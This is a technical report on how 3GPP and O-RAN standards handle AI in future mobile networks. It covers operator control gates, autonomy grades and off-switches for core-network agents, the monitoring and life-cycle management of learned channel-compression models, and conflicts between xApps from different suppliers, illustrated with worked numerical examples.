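The February draft also proposes limits on what AI may do, wherever it is located. One set of proposals, drawn from papers by vivo, SK Telecom, China Telecom and a group around LG Uplus, grades the AI's autonomy. The last column of the table below applies each grade to the vehicle as an illustration.

| Grade | What the AI may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Nothing: the core follows predefined rules | The app chooses one of the operator's standard services |
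| Advisory or "incubation" | Make recommendations, or learn without affecting traffic | The AI suggests a reservation and an engineer approves it |
| Local use | Work inside individual network functions | A model in the session function chooses the data path |
| Limited interaction | Share model-related services between functions | The session function uses another function's forecast of the route |
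| Bounded autonomy | Act alone, within technical limits that prevent critical harm | An agent reserves capacity but cannot touch emergency traffic |
| Full autonomy | Use everything the specification allows, subject to policy checks | An agent moves other customers' traffic to make room |

These grades differ from TM Forum's levels, which measure how much of the work people still do. They also combine how independently the AI acts ("advisory" and "bounded autonomy") with how widely it operates ("local use" and "limited interaction"). A model confined to one function could still act there without approval, so an operator that reports "local use" has not explained who approves the model's decisions.

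Another proposal, which the draft attributes to the Indian operator Jio Platforms among others, is a governance entity that checks agents' plans before they run. Each agent has a sensitivity tier that limits how critical its actions may be. The entity intercepts each plan and issues a "safety signature" if the plan stays within the agent's limit. A plan that changes only the pharmacist's own session might pass, but one that changes the priority rules for everyone in a cell would fail if the agent lacked clearance.

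How well this works depends on details that the draft leaves open. Several companies want agents to revise their plans as results come in. If the entity checks only the original plan, the agent may carry out something that nobody approved, so each revision would need its own signature.

Plans that are harmless individually can also cause harm together. Suppose a cell can carry 400 megabits per second of uploads. The pharmacist's plan uses only 10 of these, or 2.5%, but forty such plans would fill the cell and leave nothing for other customers. To prevent this, the entity has to track the total and enforce a limit on it, for example by reserving no more than half the cell's capacity for vehicles.

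The entity also has to be automatic. If phones in one country sent a million intents an hour, it would have to check about 278 plans a second. "Operator control" would then mean software applying rules the operator's staff wrote earlier, and the staff would see individual cases only when something went wrong.

Other proposals in the draft cover what happens when AI performs badly or an operator no longer wants it:

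- **Return to non-AI operation.** Poor performance could lead the core to update a model, choose another one or fall back to conventional rules, and later to reactivate the AI.
- **The right to disable.** The operator's policies would decide whether the core uses AI at all, and some proposals allow it to switch off only part of the AI.
- **Control per customer.** When a phone registers, the core could decide from the subscription and the operator's policy whether AI will serve it.
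- **Monitoring.** Some companies would let AI components monitor themselves, while others want a separate function to do it.

A model that is wrong about the pharmacist's link may also be wrong about its own performance, so if it monitors itself, the fallback might never start. A separate monitor could compare the delay the vehicle actually experienced with the 50 milliseconds the app requested.

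### The agreement of May 2026

The Dalian meeting made progress on control but did not settle the dispute over placement. According to Kheirkhah, who leads GSMA's work on 3GPP, the working group merged 14 papers into one text, S2-2605560, and approved it. The text contains three agreed principles and notes on points the group still has to resolve. It covers control at the level of a domain, a network or a single network function, and fallback for when AI is switched off or underperforms. It also keeps the option to run the core without AI.

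Kheirkhah said every AI-driven action in either design must pass through operator control, calling it "somehow a mandatory safety gate." ABI Research also reported a consensus that operators must be able to override AI or disable it completely. Companies from both camps support this requirement, which is the strongest commitment to oversight to come out of the dispute so far.

The commitment is so far only part of a study, and the gate will bind equipment makers only if 3GPP writes it into the Release 21 specifications. *6G's Foundations Take Shape in Dalian* (2026), by Ofinno, a company that takes part in 3GPP, says the working groups in Dalian set common starting points and deliberately left the harder design choices for later. For another part of the core, the same architecture group agreed on principles but put off deciding whether to adopt them until the study ends.

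The gate also gives outsiders no insight into how the operator uses its control. An operator could override an agent and never record why. ABI Research advised operators to demand audit trails from their suppliers, but these records would depend on contracts unless 3GPP or a regulator requires them.

### No decision in September

Brown and Brown wrote in August that 3GPP would make "critical decisions" about the core at its September plenary meetings, but the meetings did not settle where AI belongs. Tomás reported on 20 October that the question was still open. The options at that point included AI in existing network functions, which the May approvals had left out. EconoTimes' *Huawei Outlines AI-Native Core as 3GPP 6G Report Remains Draft* (2026) reported on 15 October that the study's report was still a draft. Huawei had just presented its own core for AI agents, without a deployment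 schedule.

Some operators may welcome the delay. In February their alliance, NGMN, had called for flexibility in the 6G standards because AI was changing quickly, according to Advanced Television's *AI uncertainty drives MNOs call for 6G flexibility* (2026). ABI Research thought 3GPP would most likely specify both designs and let each operator choose.

That outcome would avoid a conflict but complicate oversight. If the pharmacist's vehicle crossed a border, it might leave a network with agents in its core and enter one with a separate domain or no AI. The two operators would need to agree on which of them interprets the intent, whose limits apply and who keeps the records. The February draft postponed roaming because few companies had written about it. By April, seven proposals covered roaming for intents, but they differed on whether the home or visited network should handle the request.

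### What an off switch is worth

An operator's right to disable AI is useful only if the network still works well enough afterwards. This depends first on which requests go through the agents. In the February draft, Huawei and CATT were among those that would let agents handle all requests from phones, including ordinary ones that contain no intent. Qualcomm and NTT Docomo would send agents only the requests that contain an intent. If staff switched off the agents under Qualcomm's proposal, the pharmacist would lose her special service but could still make a phone call. Under Huawei's proposal, even ordinary connections would then need another route through the core. Nokia and LG Electronics proposed keeping such a route by ensuring that network functions always remain available through their existing operations.

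Capacity is a less visible problem. Suppose the operator reserves half of the 400-megabit cell for vehicles. Fixed rules give each vehicle 10 megabits per second for its whole trip, so the cell can serve 20. Agents can serve 30 by lowering the video quality while a vehicle waits at a light and giving the spare capacity to others. The operator sells 30 subscriptions. When staff switch off the agents a year later, the fixed rules still work, but they leave ten vehicles without a link. The operator could take more capacity from other customers or accept worse video for all the vehicles, but either choice would worsen service for some customers.

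Using the switch therefore does more harm as the agents become more useful. On the first day, an engineer who suspects a fault can turn them off with little disruption. Once hospitals and delivery companies depend on them, the engineer has to weigh a possible fault against certain disruption, and may wait for proof while the fault spreads.

At 15 km/h, the pharmacist's vehicle travels about 8 metres in two seconds, so it needs its own way to stop safely if a switch cuts its session at once. A better switch would block new requests and let the core maintain existing sessions under fixed rules until the trips end. That takes up to 20 minutes here, so an operator would still need a way to immediately stop an agent that was causing damage.

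Some services can stay independent of the agents. Brown and Brown expect 6G networks to reuse the existing 4G and 5G voice system at first, because operators must offer voice and emergency calls from launch. A phone would still need the core to connect, but the call itself would run on a system that predates the agents. This separation may not last. Ofinno reported that 3GPP began a study in Dalian on modernising the voice system, including an AI assistant that could take part in calls and draw on the AI in the 6G core. An emergency call should not depend on that assistant, and the specifications could require this explicitly.

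The separate AI domain has an advantage here because it leaves the existing core able to work without agents. Agents inside the core could offer the same protection if 3GPP kept a complete conventional path beside them, but operators would then have to pay for and maintain both. The graded controls help in either design because staff could first reduce an agent from full to bounded autonomy, or disable it in one region.

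A fallback that nobody has used for years may fail when staff need it. An operator could test the fallback by running part of its network without AI for an hour each month, at busy times as well as at night, and counting the customers it can still serve. Kheirkhah and ABI Research both describe the right to switch AI off, but neither mentions a duty to test the fallback.

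## Learned models inside the radio link

An operator can decide whether its core network uses AI agents, but it has less control over a learned model that runs partly in its base stations and partly in its customers' phones. 3GPP is writing the first specifications for a model of this kind, which compresses the reports that phones send about the radio channel. The work is part of Release 20 and applies to 5G, but Korpi and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating Interoperable Channel State Feedback Compression with Machine Learning*, expected the technique to spread further in 6G. They saw it as a possible step toward a radio link designed entirely around AI.

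### What a phone reports about the channel

A base station with many antennas can aim its signal by giving each antenna a weight, which sets the strength and timing of that antenna's signal. With the right weights, the waves reinforce each other at the phone. These weights depend on the walls, vehicles and people in the area, so they change as the phone moves.

To find the best weights, the base station sends known test signals from its antenna ports (a port is an antenna, or a group of antennas, that phones measure as one). The phone measures what arrives, calculates the weights and reports them. Engineers call this report channel state information, or CSI.

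A full report would be long. If a base station has 32 ports and divides its frequencies into 13 bands, with one weight per port in each band, the phone would have to report 416 weights. Each weight consists of two numbers, so at 8 bits per number the report takes 6,656 bits. *AI/ML Life Cycle Management for Interoperable AI Native RAN* (Huang, Wen and Li, 2025) gives a typical reporting interval of 40 to 160 milliseconds. If 200 phones each sent a full report every 40 milliseconds, they would use about 33 megabits per second of the cell's upload capacity.

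Today's phones shorten the report with a codebook, a set of weight patterns that 3GPP publishes. The phone picks the pattern closest to its measurements and sends its code. This loses detail, but anyone with the specification can look up the weights a code stands for.

### An encoder in the phone and a decoder in the base station

The AI version replaces the codebook with two neural networks:

1. The phone measures the channel and calculates the 832 numbers.
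2. The encoder, a small neural network in the phone, turns them into 32 numbers between 0 and 1.
3. The phone rounds each number to one of four values, which takes 2 bits. Huawei proposed 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, so 0.30 becomes 0.375 and 0.81 becomes 0.875.
4. The phone sends the result, which is 32 × 2 = 64 bits, or about a hundredth of the full report.
5. The decoder, a larger neural network in the base station, reconstructs the 832 numbers from the 64 bits.

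The base station can request longer, more detailed reports. In February 2026, 3GPP agreed on formats ranging from 32 to 384 bits for a single data stream (3GPP, *Session Notes of AI 9.1*, 2026).

No specification can list what each pattern of 64 bits means, because the two networks develop their own code during training. A different decoder may turn the same bits into useless weights, so an investigator with a recording of the bits also needs the right version of the decoder to find out what the phone reported.

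### Measuring the accuracy

3GPP's usual measure of accuracy is the squared generalised cosine similarity, or SGCS. It compares the true weights *w* with the reconstructed weights *v*:

*SGCS = |vᴴw|² / (‖v‖² × ‖w‖²)*

For real numbers, the numerator is the sum of the two lists' entry-by-entry products, squared. The denominator is the sum of the squares of one list times the sum of the squares of the other, so a perfect reconstruction scores 1.

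Suppose a base station has four antennas and the true weights are (1, 1, 1, 1). If the decoder loses the last weight and returns (1, 1, 1, 0), the score is 3² / (3 × 4) = 0.75. If it gets the sign of the last weight wrong and returns (1, 1, 1, −1), the score is 2² / (4 × 4) = 0.25. The wrong sign lowers the score more because the fourth antenna's signal cancels part of the others. For a phone with one receiving antenna, the score is also the share of the best possible signal power that reaches it, so the sign error reduces that power by three quarters.

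Companies' simulation results appear in 3GPP's *FL summary 1 on CSI compression via two-sided model* (2026). The phone maker vivo reported these scores for the strongest and weakest of four data streams, which a base station can send to one phone at the same time:

| Bits per stream | Strongest stream | Weakest stream |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| 128 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| 192 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
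| 256 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 384 | 0.92 | 0.72 |

Other companies' scores for 64 bits ranged from 0.62 (Futurewei) to 0.84 (MediaTek). Each company used its own models and simulations, so a regulator can learn little from a score without knowing the conditions that produced it.

A report can also be accurate enough for one phone and still harm others. Ericsson simulated a 64-bit setting that lets phones report on three or four streams with very few bits for each. Throughput rose by 5% when the cell used 20% of its radio capacity. It fell by 7% at 50% use and by 6% at 70%, because badly aimed signals interfere with other phones. Ericsson opposed the setting, but 3GPP adopted it at the same meeting. An operator that measures only SGCS would miss this effect because the score does not change with the cell's load.

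### What the gains are measured against

3GPP's *Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) for NR air interface* (TR 38.843, 2023) covered channel compression, beam aiming and phone positioning. Release 19 then added specifications for beams and positioning. 3GPP continued to study the balance between gain and complexity for compression, according to *Industrial Viewpoints on RAN Technologies for 6G* (2025). 3GPP's second study gathered ten sets of results and compared the models with the detailed Release 16 codebook, a demanding baseline.

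Companies have since announced much larger gains from equipment tests. Temcom reported that throughput rose by 51% in a test by Qualcomm and the instrument maker Rohde & Schwarz, in which a test instrument emulated the network side. The baseline was the simplest feedback in Release 15 with a single set of weights for all frequencies, so the gain over the Release 16 codebook would probably be smaller.

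Samsung Research's *Large Scale AI CSI Compression for 6G FR3* reports a 34.7% gain over a codebook in an over-the-air test with 256 antenna ports. The full channel report gets longer as ports are added, which is one reason the technique appeals to 6G designers. Samsung did not tune the model to the test site, an encouraging sign that it can work in new places. But the test used only one radio system, so it does not show how an encoder would behave in millions of phones when paired with other companies' decoders.

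### Halves from different companies

The easiest way to make an encoder and decoder compatible is to train them together. That requires one company to have both, or two companies to exchange data at every training step. But phone and network companies compete on the quality of their models, and Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) noted in *Towards AI-Native RAN* that many are reluctant to disclose proprietary information.

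3GPP has therefore concentrated on separate training, in which each company develops its own half. But *Contrastive Predictive Coding with Compression for Enhanced Channel State Feedback* (July 2026) found that most published work still trains both halves in one place. Those models may be less accurate in a network where the halves come from different companies.

The number of combinations also grows quickly. Suppose six companies make encoders with five versions each in use, and four companies make decoders with three versions each. That gives 30 encoders and 12 decoders, or 360 pairs, and each new encoder version adds 12 more. Testing the original 360 pairs with six report lengths takes 2,160 tests, and varying the number of antennas or the surroundings would require more.

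Release 20 includes three ways to make separately trained halves fit together, which *A Tale of Two Mobile Generations* (2025) also describes:

- **A reference model.** 3GPP publishes a complete encoder or decoder, and each company trains its own half to work with it.
- **Shared parameters.** 3GPP fixes the structure of the encoder, and the network company gives the phone company the numbers that fill it.
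- **Shared data.** The network company supplies examples of channels with the matching compressed reports, and the phone company trains an encoder to reproduce them.

With a reference model, the companies in the example could run 42 tests, one for each encoder and decoder, instead of 360. But an encoder and a decoder that each work well with the reference may still perform worse with each other, because their small deviations from it can add up. An operator would still need to test at least the pairs that serve most of its customers.

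Huang and colleagues raised a different objection, that a fixed reference limits how far companies can adapt their models to local conditions, which is one of the main advantages of using AI. It could also delay new kinds of neural network, since 3GPP would have to update the reference before companies could adopt them. But a fixed reference would help testers compare results from year to year.

A phone and base station also have to confirm that their halves match, which they do with a pairing ID. In February 2026, 3GPP agreed to link each ID to a fully standardised reference model when companies use that method. A matching ID means that both halves were developed for the same reference, but two phones with the same ID may contain different encoders. So to trace a fault to one company's update, the operator also needs the phone's software version.

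### The missing comparison

Calculating the SGCS requires both the true weights and the reconstructed ones. The phone has its own measurement of the true weights but no decoder to produce the reconstructed ones. The base station has the reconstructed weights, but it normally has no measurement of the channel to compare them with. In many networks it cannot infer the channel from the phone's transmissions, because phones send and receive on different frequencies, where the channel differs.

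One of two direct ways to bring the halves of the comparison together is for the phone to send its true weights from time to time. In the example these take 6,656 bits, so sending them with every hundredth report would roughly double the traffic that compression was supposed to reduce. A better format would need fewer bits, but any bits used for checking would still reduce the saving.

The other option is to put a copy of the decoder in the phone, which could then calculate the score itself. Huang and colleagues pointed out that this would make the phone much more complex, since the design deliberately puts the larger neural network in the base station. The network company would also have to share the decoder it wanted to keep secret. A smaller substitute could avoid both problems, but it would only estimate the score, and that estimate can fail in the same unfamiliar conditions as the model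 it checks.

The base station can also track indirect signs of a model's performance. Li and colleagues suggested measuring the share of data blocks that arrive with errors, the average data speed across users and the data speed of the slowest 5%. These measures show whether customers receive good service, which matters more than any score, but they also change for many other reasons, such as a crowded cell or a failing antenna.

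### Life-cycle management

3GPP uses the term life-cycle management for everything that happens to a model from training to retirement. In the framework that Huang and colleagues describe, one component collects data, a second trains models, a third stores them and a fourth runs them. A management component uses the measurements to decide whether to keep a model, switch to another or return to conventional operation.

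A network can identify the AI models on a phone in two ways. In identification by function, the phone reports what it can do, such as predict the channel, but not which model it uses. This lets phone makers improve their models freely. In identification by model, the phone also reports a model ID and version, which takes more signalling but lets the operator link a fault to a particular version.

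| Step | What the operator can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Identification by function | What the phone's AI can do | Which model does it, and when an update replaced that model |
| Identification by model | The model's ID and version | How the model works and what data it learned from |
| Activation | When and where the model started working | Whether its training covered the conditions there |
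| Monitoring | A warning, a score or the underlying measurements | Why the accuracy fell |
| Switching | Which model took over | Whether the new model is better, until new measurements arrive |
| Fallback | When conventional reporting resumed | Whether the model, the phone or the radio conditions caused the problem |

The middle column shows what an operator can learn, though the operator does not always record it. The base station makes many of these decisions in a supplier's software, so the operator depends on that supplier to log them.

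Monitoring is easiest for channel prediction, which Release 19 already covers. A bus at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres in 100 milliseconds, so the phone's channel report can be out of date before the base station uses it. A model in the phone can predict the channel 4 or 8 milliseconds ahead. The phone then measures the channel and compares it with the prediction, without needing a decoder.

Huang and colleagues describe three ways to pass on the result:

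- **Type 1, a warning.** The phone calculates the SGCS and sends a single bit if the score stays below a threshold for a set number of checks in a row.
- **Type 2, the measurements.** The phone sends the predicted and the actual channel, and the base station calculates the score. This uses the most capacity, so it mainly serves to find faults.
- **Type 3, the score.** The phone sends the SGCS itself, for instance in 8 bits, and the base station compares it with the threshold.

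A warning can miss a persistent problem. Suppose a phone sends a warning only after five consecutive scores below 0.75, and its scores repeat the pattern 0.70, 0.71, 0.69, 0.72, 0.76. Four out of five scores are too low, but the phone never sends a warning. Type 3 would reveal the pattern, although the base station would have to rely on the phone's arithmetic. Only Type 2 lets the network check the calculation, and an operator could use it on a small random sample of phones.

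3GPP's *38.300v19.3.0*, the general description of the 5G radio network, has the base station make the management decisions for models in both the phone and the network. For a model in the phone, the base station also starts the monitoring. For a model in the network, it calculates the performance itself and does not inform the phone of its decisions. A phone maker investigating a series of bad connections therefore cannot tell from the phone's records alone whether the network switched one of its own models on or off.

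Huang and colleagues describe corrections of a few kilobytes that adjust some of a model's layers without changing the base model. Two phones with the same base model but different corrections could behave differently, so an audit trail would need to include every correction as well as the model's version.

### Drift

A radio model learns from the channels in its training data and can become less accurate when conditions change, a problem engineers call drift. A new tower block can change the reflections in a street, an operator can install antennas with a different layout, and a phone maker can move the antennas in its next model. Each of these changes makes the neural network's earlier test results less reliable, even though the network itself is the same.

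Huang and colleagues recommended that networks also track the data going into a model. If the measurements no longer resemble the training data, the network could switch models before accuracy falls. They noted that 3GPP had so far concentrated on a model's output.

Deciding what to do after an alarm is difficult too. A weak signal can make predictions less accurate even when the model still fits its surroundings, in which case replacing the model would not help.

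At network scale, a small fault may be harder to notice than a large one. Suppose a phone maker updates the encoder in 10 million phones and the average score falls from 0.85 to 0.75. A phone with one receiving antenna would lose about 12% of its signal power. Few calls would drop, but many base stations would need more capacity to deliver the same data, and each operator might blame its own network. Someone would find the common cause only by grouping results from several operators by encoder version.

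### What Releases 19 and 20 settled, and what 6G leaves open

Release 19 specified a general framework for one-sided models, which work without a matching model at the other end. It supports beam management, channel prediction and positioning. For channel prediction, 3GPP allows only models in the phone.

Release 20 adds the framework for two-sided models and uses it for channel compression. This compression works across antennas and frequencies but does not use earlier reports from the same phone. Under ATIS's timetable, the protocols freeze in March 2027 and the message formats in June 2027, so the specifications are still unfinished in late 2026.

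3GPP delegates working on performance agreed that the training data and reference model should cover up to four data streams, but assumed the performance requirements would cover at most two. In simulations by vivo, the third and fourth streams had the lowest accuracy, so an encoder could meet the requirements while performing badly on those streams. An operator that plans to use four streams would have to test them itself.

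The study of the 6G radio link was 19% complete in April 2026 and should end in June 2027. According to Huang and colleagues, its objectives include life-cycle management. Li and colleagues listed further candidate uses of AI in 6G, including neural-network receivers, interference prediction and correction of amplifier distortion. If several of these models work on the same signal, a bad result from one becomes the input of the next. Li and colleagues criticised 5G's monitoring for treating each use separately, and the 6G study has not yet settled how to monitor the models together.

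### China Mobile's field trial

Li and colleagues, most of them at China Mobile's research institute, also reported results from a trial of AI in a working radio network. The operator ran the trial from January to December 2024 with more than 5,000 5G-Advanced base stations in 31 cities. The models recognised what customers were doing, diagnosed poor connections and saved energy, but the trial did not test channel compression.

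Existing base stations lacked the computing power for this, so China Mobile added central computing units that each serve a group of stations. In one set-up, the system followed 4,800 users across eight base stations in real time. It distinguished more than 1,000 applications with over 95% accuracy, and the network could then prioritize selected customers' traffic.

| Use | Result |
|---|---|
| Short videos | Average radio delay fell from 43.0 to 32.0 milliseconds |
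| Scanning QR codes | Average radio delay fell from 18.5 to 14.5 milliseconds |
| Diagnosing poor connections | Accuracy improved by 20% over conventional rules |
| Saving energy, with AI in network management | 26.6% less energy than with no energy-saving measures |
| Saving energy, with central computing units as well | 34.2% less energy than with no energy-saving measures |

AI accounts for only part of the energy savings. Conventional methods, which use fixed times and traffic thresholds, already saved about 21.3%. AI added 5.3 percentage points in the first version and 12.9 in the second, a substantial gain for a large operator.

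The delay results cover only the applications that the system favoured, not other customers' traffic, which shared the same radio capacity. At 95% accuracy, the system could also misidentify the applications of up to 240 of the 4,800 users at any moment. This matters little for a video, but the operator would need a stricter standard before letting such a model decide which traffic can wait. The results also omit the number of wrong decisions and of returns to conventional operation, the figures an overseer would most want.

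In the trial, the lack of a standard interface between central units and base stations from different suppliers made it harder for their models to work together. Li and colleagues also judged the current 5G framework insufficient for commercial use because it lacks drift detection during operation, validation before deployment and continuous learning. They wanted 6G to track the versions of models and datasets, test updates in a digital twin and support a return to non-AI methods.

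These gaps matter more as the trial grows. Its second phase covers 475,000 base stations. At one central unit for every eight stations, it would need about 59,000 units, and a faulty update could reach all of them.

Li and colleagues argued that such controls belong in Release 21, the first 6G release, because operators buy most of their equipment to the first release of a generation and adopt few later additions. They cited China's high-speed railway, where trains travel at up to 350 km/h and the speed distorts the radio signal. 3GPP added improvements for this in Release 16, one release after the first 5G specifications, and they remain less widely available in the live network. If monitoring misses Release 21, it could also be less widely available, while the models it was meant to monitor are already in use.

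## Several AI applications controlling the same base stations

The open radio access network, or O-RAN, is a design with standard interfaces between suppliers, which China Mobile's trial lacked. It lets an operator buy control software for its base stations from several companies and run it on one platform. The programs share antennas, frequencies and customers, so one can undo the work of another.

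### One controller, many suppliers

The O-RAN Alliance, the industry group behind the design, splits the base station into three units that can come from different companies. The operator installs control applications on a platform above these units, called the RAN intelligent controller (RIC). Applications on its faster tier, called xApps, act within 10 milliseconds to 1 second. Those on its slower tier, called rApps, take longer than a second and handle work such as setting policies.

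An xApp subscribes to a base station's reports on measures such as the number of connected phones and their data speeds. It uses these reports to calculate a new setting, which it sends back in a control message. *Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks* (Wadud, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 106 papers, cites industry analysts who count more than 50 independent companies building xApps and rApps. It also cites plans for controllers that can hold "potentially hundreds of xApps".

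O-RAN's specifications require suppliers to train and validate their models offline, but Cinemre (2025) noted that conflicts can still arise as conditions change. A supplier's test shows whether an application meets its own goal when the rest of the network behaves as the tester expects, but in a live network other applications keep changing the conditions.

Automatic functions in 4G networks also worked against each other before O-RAN existed, but one supplier usually wrote them all and could list every interaction. O-RAN suppliers do not have to show each other the logic their applications use.

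### Direct, indirect and implicit conflicts

O-RAN's specifications distinguish three kinds of conflict. In a direct conflict, two applications set the same parameter to different values. Wadud and colleagues give the example of the handover offset, a number that makes phones leave a cell earlier or later. A load-balancing application changes it to move customers out of a crowded cell, and a handover application changes it back to prevent premature handovers. The later message replaces the earlier one, and the application that sent the earlier one isn't notified. O-RAN SC's *Conflict Management via E2 Guidance* (2023), a design from the community that writes open-source software for O-RAN, describes a customer "ping-ponged" between two cells in this way.

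In an indirect conflict, the applications set different parameters that affect the same measured result. For example, one might tilt an antenna while another changes the handover offset, and both actions move the boundary at which phones change cells.

An implicit conflict arises when applications affect each other through a link that nobody foresaw. For example, an energy-saving application switches off one of a cell's frequency bands, and the cell becomes congested. The application that manages service quality then measures falling data speeds but has no data to explain them.

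*AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) criticised the Alliance's definitions as incomplete and found the difference between indirect and implicit conflicts hard to understand. Researchers draw the line in different places. For Wadud and colleagues, a conflict is indirect if engineers already know the link between the setting and the result, and implicit if the link only shows up during operation. *Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference* (2025) calls a conflict implicit when one setting changes another. In its example, the width of a cell's frequency band changes how much capacity a second application can distribute. Any radio engineer could predict that effect, so the conflict would be indirect under Wadud and colleagues' definition, and two operators could report the same incident under different names.

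### A cell that keeps switching off

An invented example shows how two sound applications can cause trouble together. Three cells, North, Middle and South, lie in a row along a main road, and each can serve 200 active users. The operator runs two applications from different companies:

- **Load balancing.** When a cell is more than 80% full, the application moves users to the emptiest neighbouring cell until the busy one is down to 70%.
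- **Energy saving.** The application switches off a cell that is less than 40% full, provided that the neighbours have room for its users and neither is more than 80% full. It switches the cell back on when a neighbour is more than 90% full.

| Step | North | Middle | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Evening traffic | 180 users (90%) | 30 (15%) | 100 (50%) |
| 2. Load balancing moves 40 users from North to Middle | 140 (70%) | 70 (35%) | 100 (50%) |
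| 3. Energy saving switches Middle off | 195 (98%) | Off | 115 (58%) |
| 4. Energy saving switches Middle back on | 180 (90%) | 30 (15%) | 100 (50%) |

Before step 3, the energy-saving application finds 160 free places in North and South for Middle's 70 users, so its check succeeds. But 40 of those users came from North and return there, and the other 30 split equally between the two cells. North is now almost full, so the application switches Middle back on. The cell's 30 original users return, and the cycle starts again.

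Neither application would cause this problem alone. Without load balancing, North would stay at 90% and the energy-saving application would leave Middle on. Without energy saving, the network would stay at step 2, which is a good result. The problem occurs because load balancing removes the sign of overload that the energy-saving application's safety rule depends on.

Each cycle causes 140 handovers. If a cycle takes ten minutes, the network makes 840 handovers an hour even though no customer has moved. Explaining any single decision would not reveal the loop, because each decision follows correctly from the measurements at that moment. An investigator would have to put both applications' logs on one timeline.

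This conflict is indirect because one application sets handovers and the other switches cells on and off, but both change the cells' loads. It would be implicit under Wadud and colleagues' definition if nobody at the operator had recorded this shared effect.

### How the number of tests grows

The operator could have found the loop by testing the two applications together, but testing every pair quickly becomes impractical as applications are added, because *n* applications form *n* × (*n* − 1) / 2 pairs. The last column assumes ten minutes per pair.

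| Applications | Pairs | Groups of three | Time to test all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 hour |
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 7.5 hours |
| 50 | 1,225 | 19,600 | 8.5 days |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | 34 days |

At ten minutes per test, testing every group of three among 100 applications would take about three years. Updating one application would mean repeating 99 pair tests. Each test would also cover only one traffic pattern, and the loop on the main road occurs only when North is crowded and Middle is quiet.

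Timing multiplies the work again, because a pair of applications that works well at one speed may fail at another. *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN* (Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues, 2026) notes that two applications acting every second can make a setting swing back and forth. If one acts every 0.1 seconds and the other every 5 seconds, the faster one prevails.

### Profiling each application once

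PACIFISTA, a framework that researchers at Northeastern University in Boston developed with Deutsche Telekom, assesses conflicts between applications without running them together. The operator runs each application alone in a sandbox, a test network without real customers, and records its settings and their results as a profile. The framework then compares the profiles of any two applications, scores the severity of their conflict from 0 to 1, and proposes a set of applications that can run together.

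In their 2026 study, Brach del Prever and colleagues used this method on two xApps designed to conflict. One saved energy by giving phones fewer resource blocks, the small portions of frequency that a base station distributes. The other gave phones more blocks to speed up their connections. The test network, Colosseum, uses real radio equipment but emulates the signals' path through the air, in this case through the centre of Rome. The test used one base station with 50 blocks and three phones, which together requested 3.5 megabits per second.

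The researchers compared two applications' profiles by plotting how often each application assigned at most a given number of blocks. The largest vertical gap between the two curves was 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the applications almost never made similar choices. For data speed, the gap was only 0.34, and the severity score, which uses the area between the curves, was 0.20. The phones' demand was light, so even the smaller allocation was probably enough most of the time. The same two applications could score much higher in a crowded cell.

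PACIFISTA's score does not show what service customers would get, so the 2026 study added a prediction. The latest message always determines the setting, which means that an application that sends messages more often controls it for longer. Each profile therefore gets a weight:

*weight = (1 / the application's interval) / (sum of 1 / interval for all applications)*

If the energy-saving application acts every 2 seconds and the other every 10, the weights are 0.5 / 0.6 = 83% and 0.1 / 0.6 = 17%. The predicted result is the weighted average of the two profiles.

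The researchers then ran both applications together at three combinations of intervals. For data speed, the largest gap between the predicted and measured curves ranged from 0.08 to 0.17, a good match given that the method had used no data from the two running together. The prediction for resource blocks was worse, with a gap of 0.45 when the energy-saving application acted more often. That application always leaves enough blocks to meet the phones' requests and changes the allocation by only three blocks at a time, so it rarely reached the low values in its own profile.

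Brach del Prever and colleagues acknowledged that the method assumes each application behaves the same alongside other applications as it does alone. The energy-saving application on the main road breaks this assumption. Its profile for a crowded North would show that it never switches Middle off, so the comparison would not detect the loop.

According to Wadud and colleagues, a team at Ericsson instead used live data from about 800 cells to predict how a proposed change in settings would affect performance. The data reflect real traffic, but data recorded before an application was added cannot include conflicts involving it.

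### Fixed priorities

Another remedy is to decide in advance which application wins. Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN*, tested this with real radio signals, one base station and three Samsung phones at a test centre near Washington. The base station had two network slices, one for priority customers and one for ordinary customers. Every 10 seconds, two xApps each calculated how to divide the resource blocks between the slices:

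- The first averaged the priority slice's share of the phones with an equal share for each slice.
- The second always divided the blocks equally.

With one phone in each slice, both applications gave each slice a 50% share. After a minute, a third phone joined the priority slice, which then had two of the three phones. The first application raised that slice's share to (67% + 50%) / 2 = 58%, while the second kept it at 50%. A test with only the first two phones would not have revealed this conflict.

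Although the disagreement was small, in one run the speed of the phone in the ordinary slice swung between about 10 and 24 megabits per second, far more than would be expected from the change in its share (from 50% to 42%). The researchers then had the controller check every message and reject the second application's messages whenever they conflicted with the first's.

| | Average speed | Average variability (standard deviation) |
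|---|---|---|
| Ten runs without the rule | 14.2 Mbit/s | 2.96 Mbit/s |
| Ten runs with the rule | 15.1 Mbit/s | 0.65 Mbit/s |

The rule cut variability by 78%. The gain in average speed is less certain because the runs with the rule ranged from 10.7 to 17.6 megabits per second. The published averages combine all the phones, so they do not show how much ordinary customers lost to priority customers.

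A priority rule works only if it is applied to every message. In O-RAN SC's 2023 design, an xApp can ask the conflict manager for guidance before it acts, but it can also send its message without asking. The manager's reply also has a field named "isRequestConflicting", which is true when the request does *not* conflict. If a supplier relied on the name, its xApp would send the conflicting messages and hold back the others.

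The rule that Sultana and colleagues tested would not stop the loop on the main road, because the two applications never set the same parameter. Adamczyk and Kliks, who designed the underlying framework, also proposed grouping parameters that affect the same results. If engineers put handover offsets and cell switching in one group, the controller could detect the conflict before it acted on either message. It would still miss conflicts that arise through links missing from the list.

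### A supervising application

A fixed rule triggers an intervention in every conflict, including harmless ones. Simulations that Wadud and colleagues reviewed suggest that two applications can safely share a parameter if their acceptable ranges of results overlap. A supervising application can assess each conflict separately.

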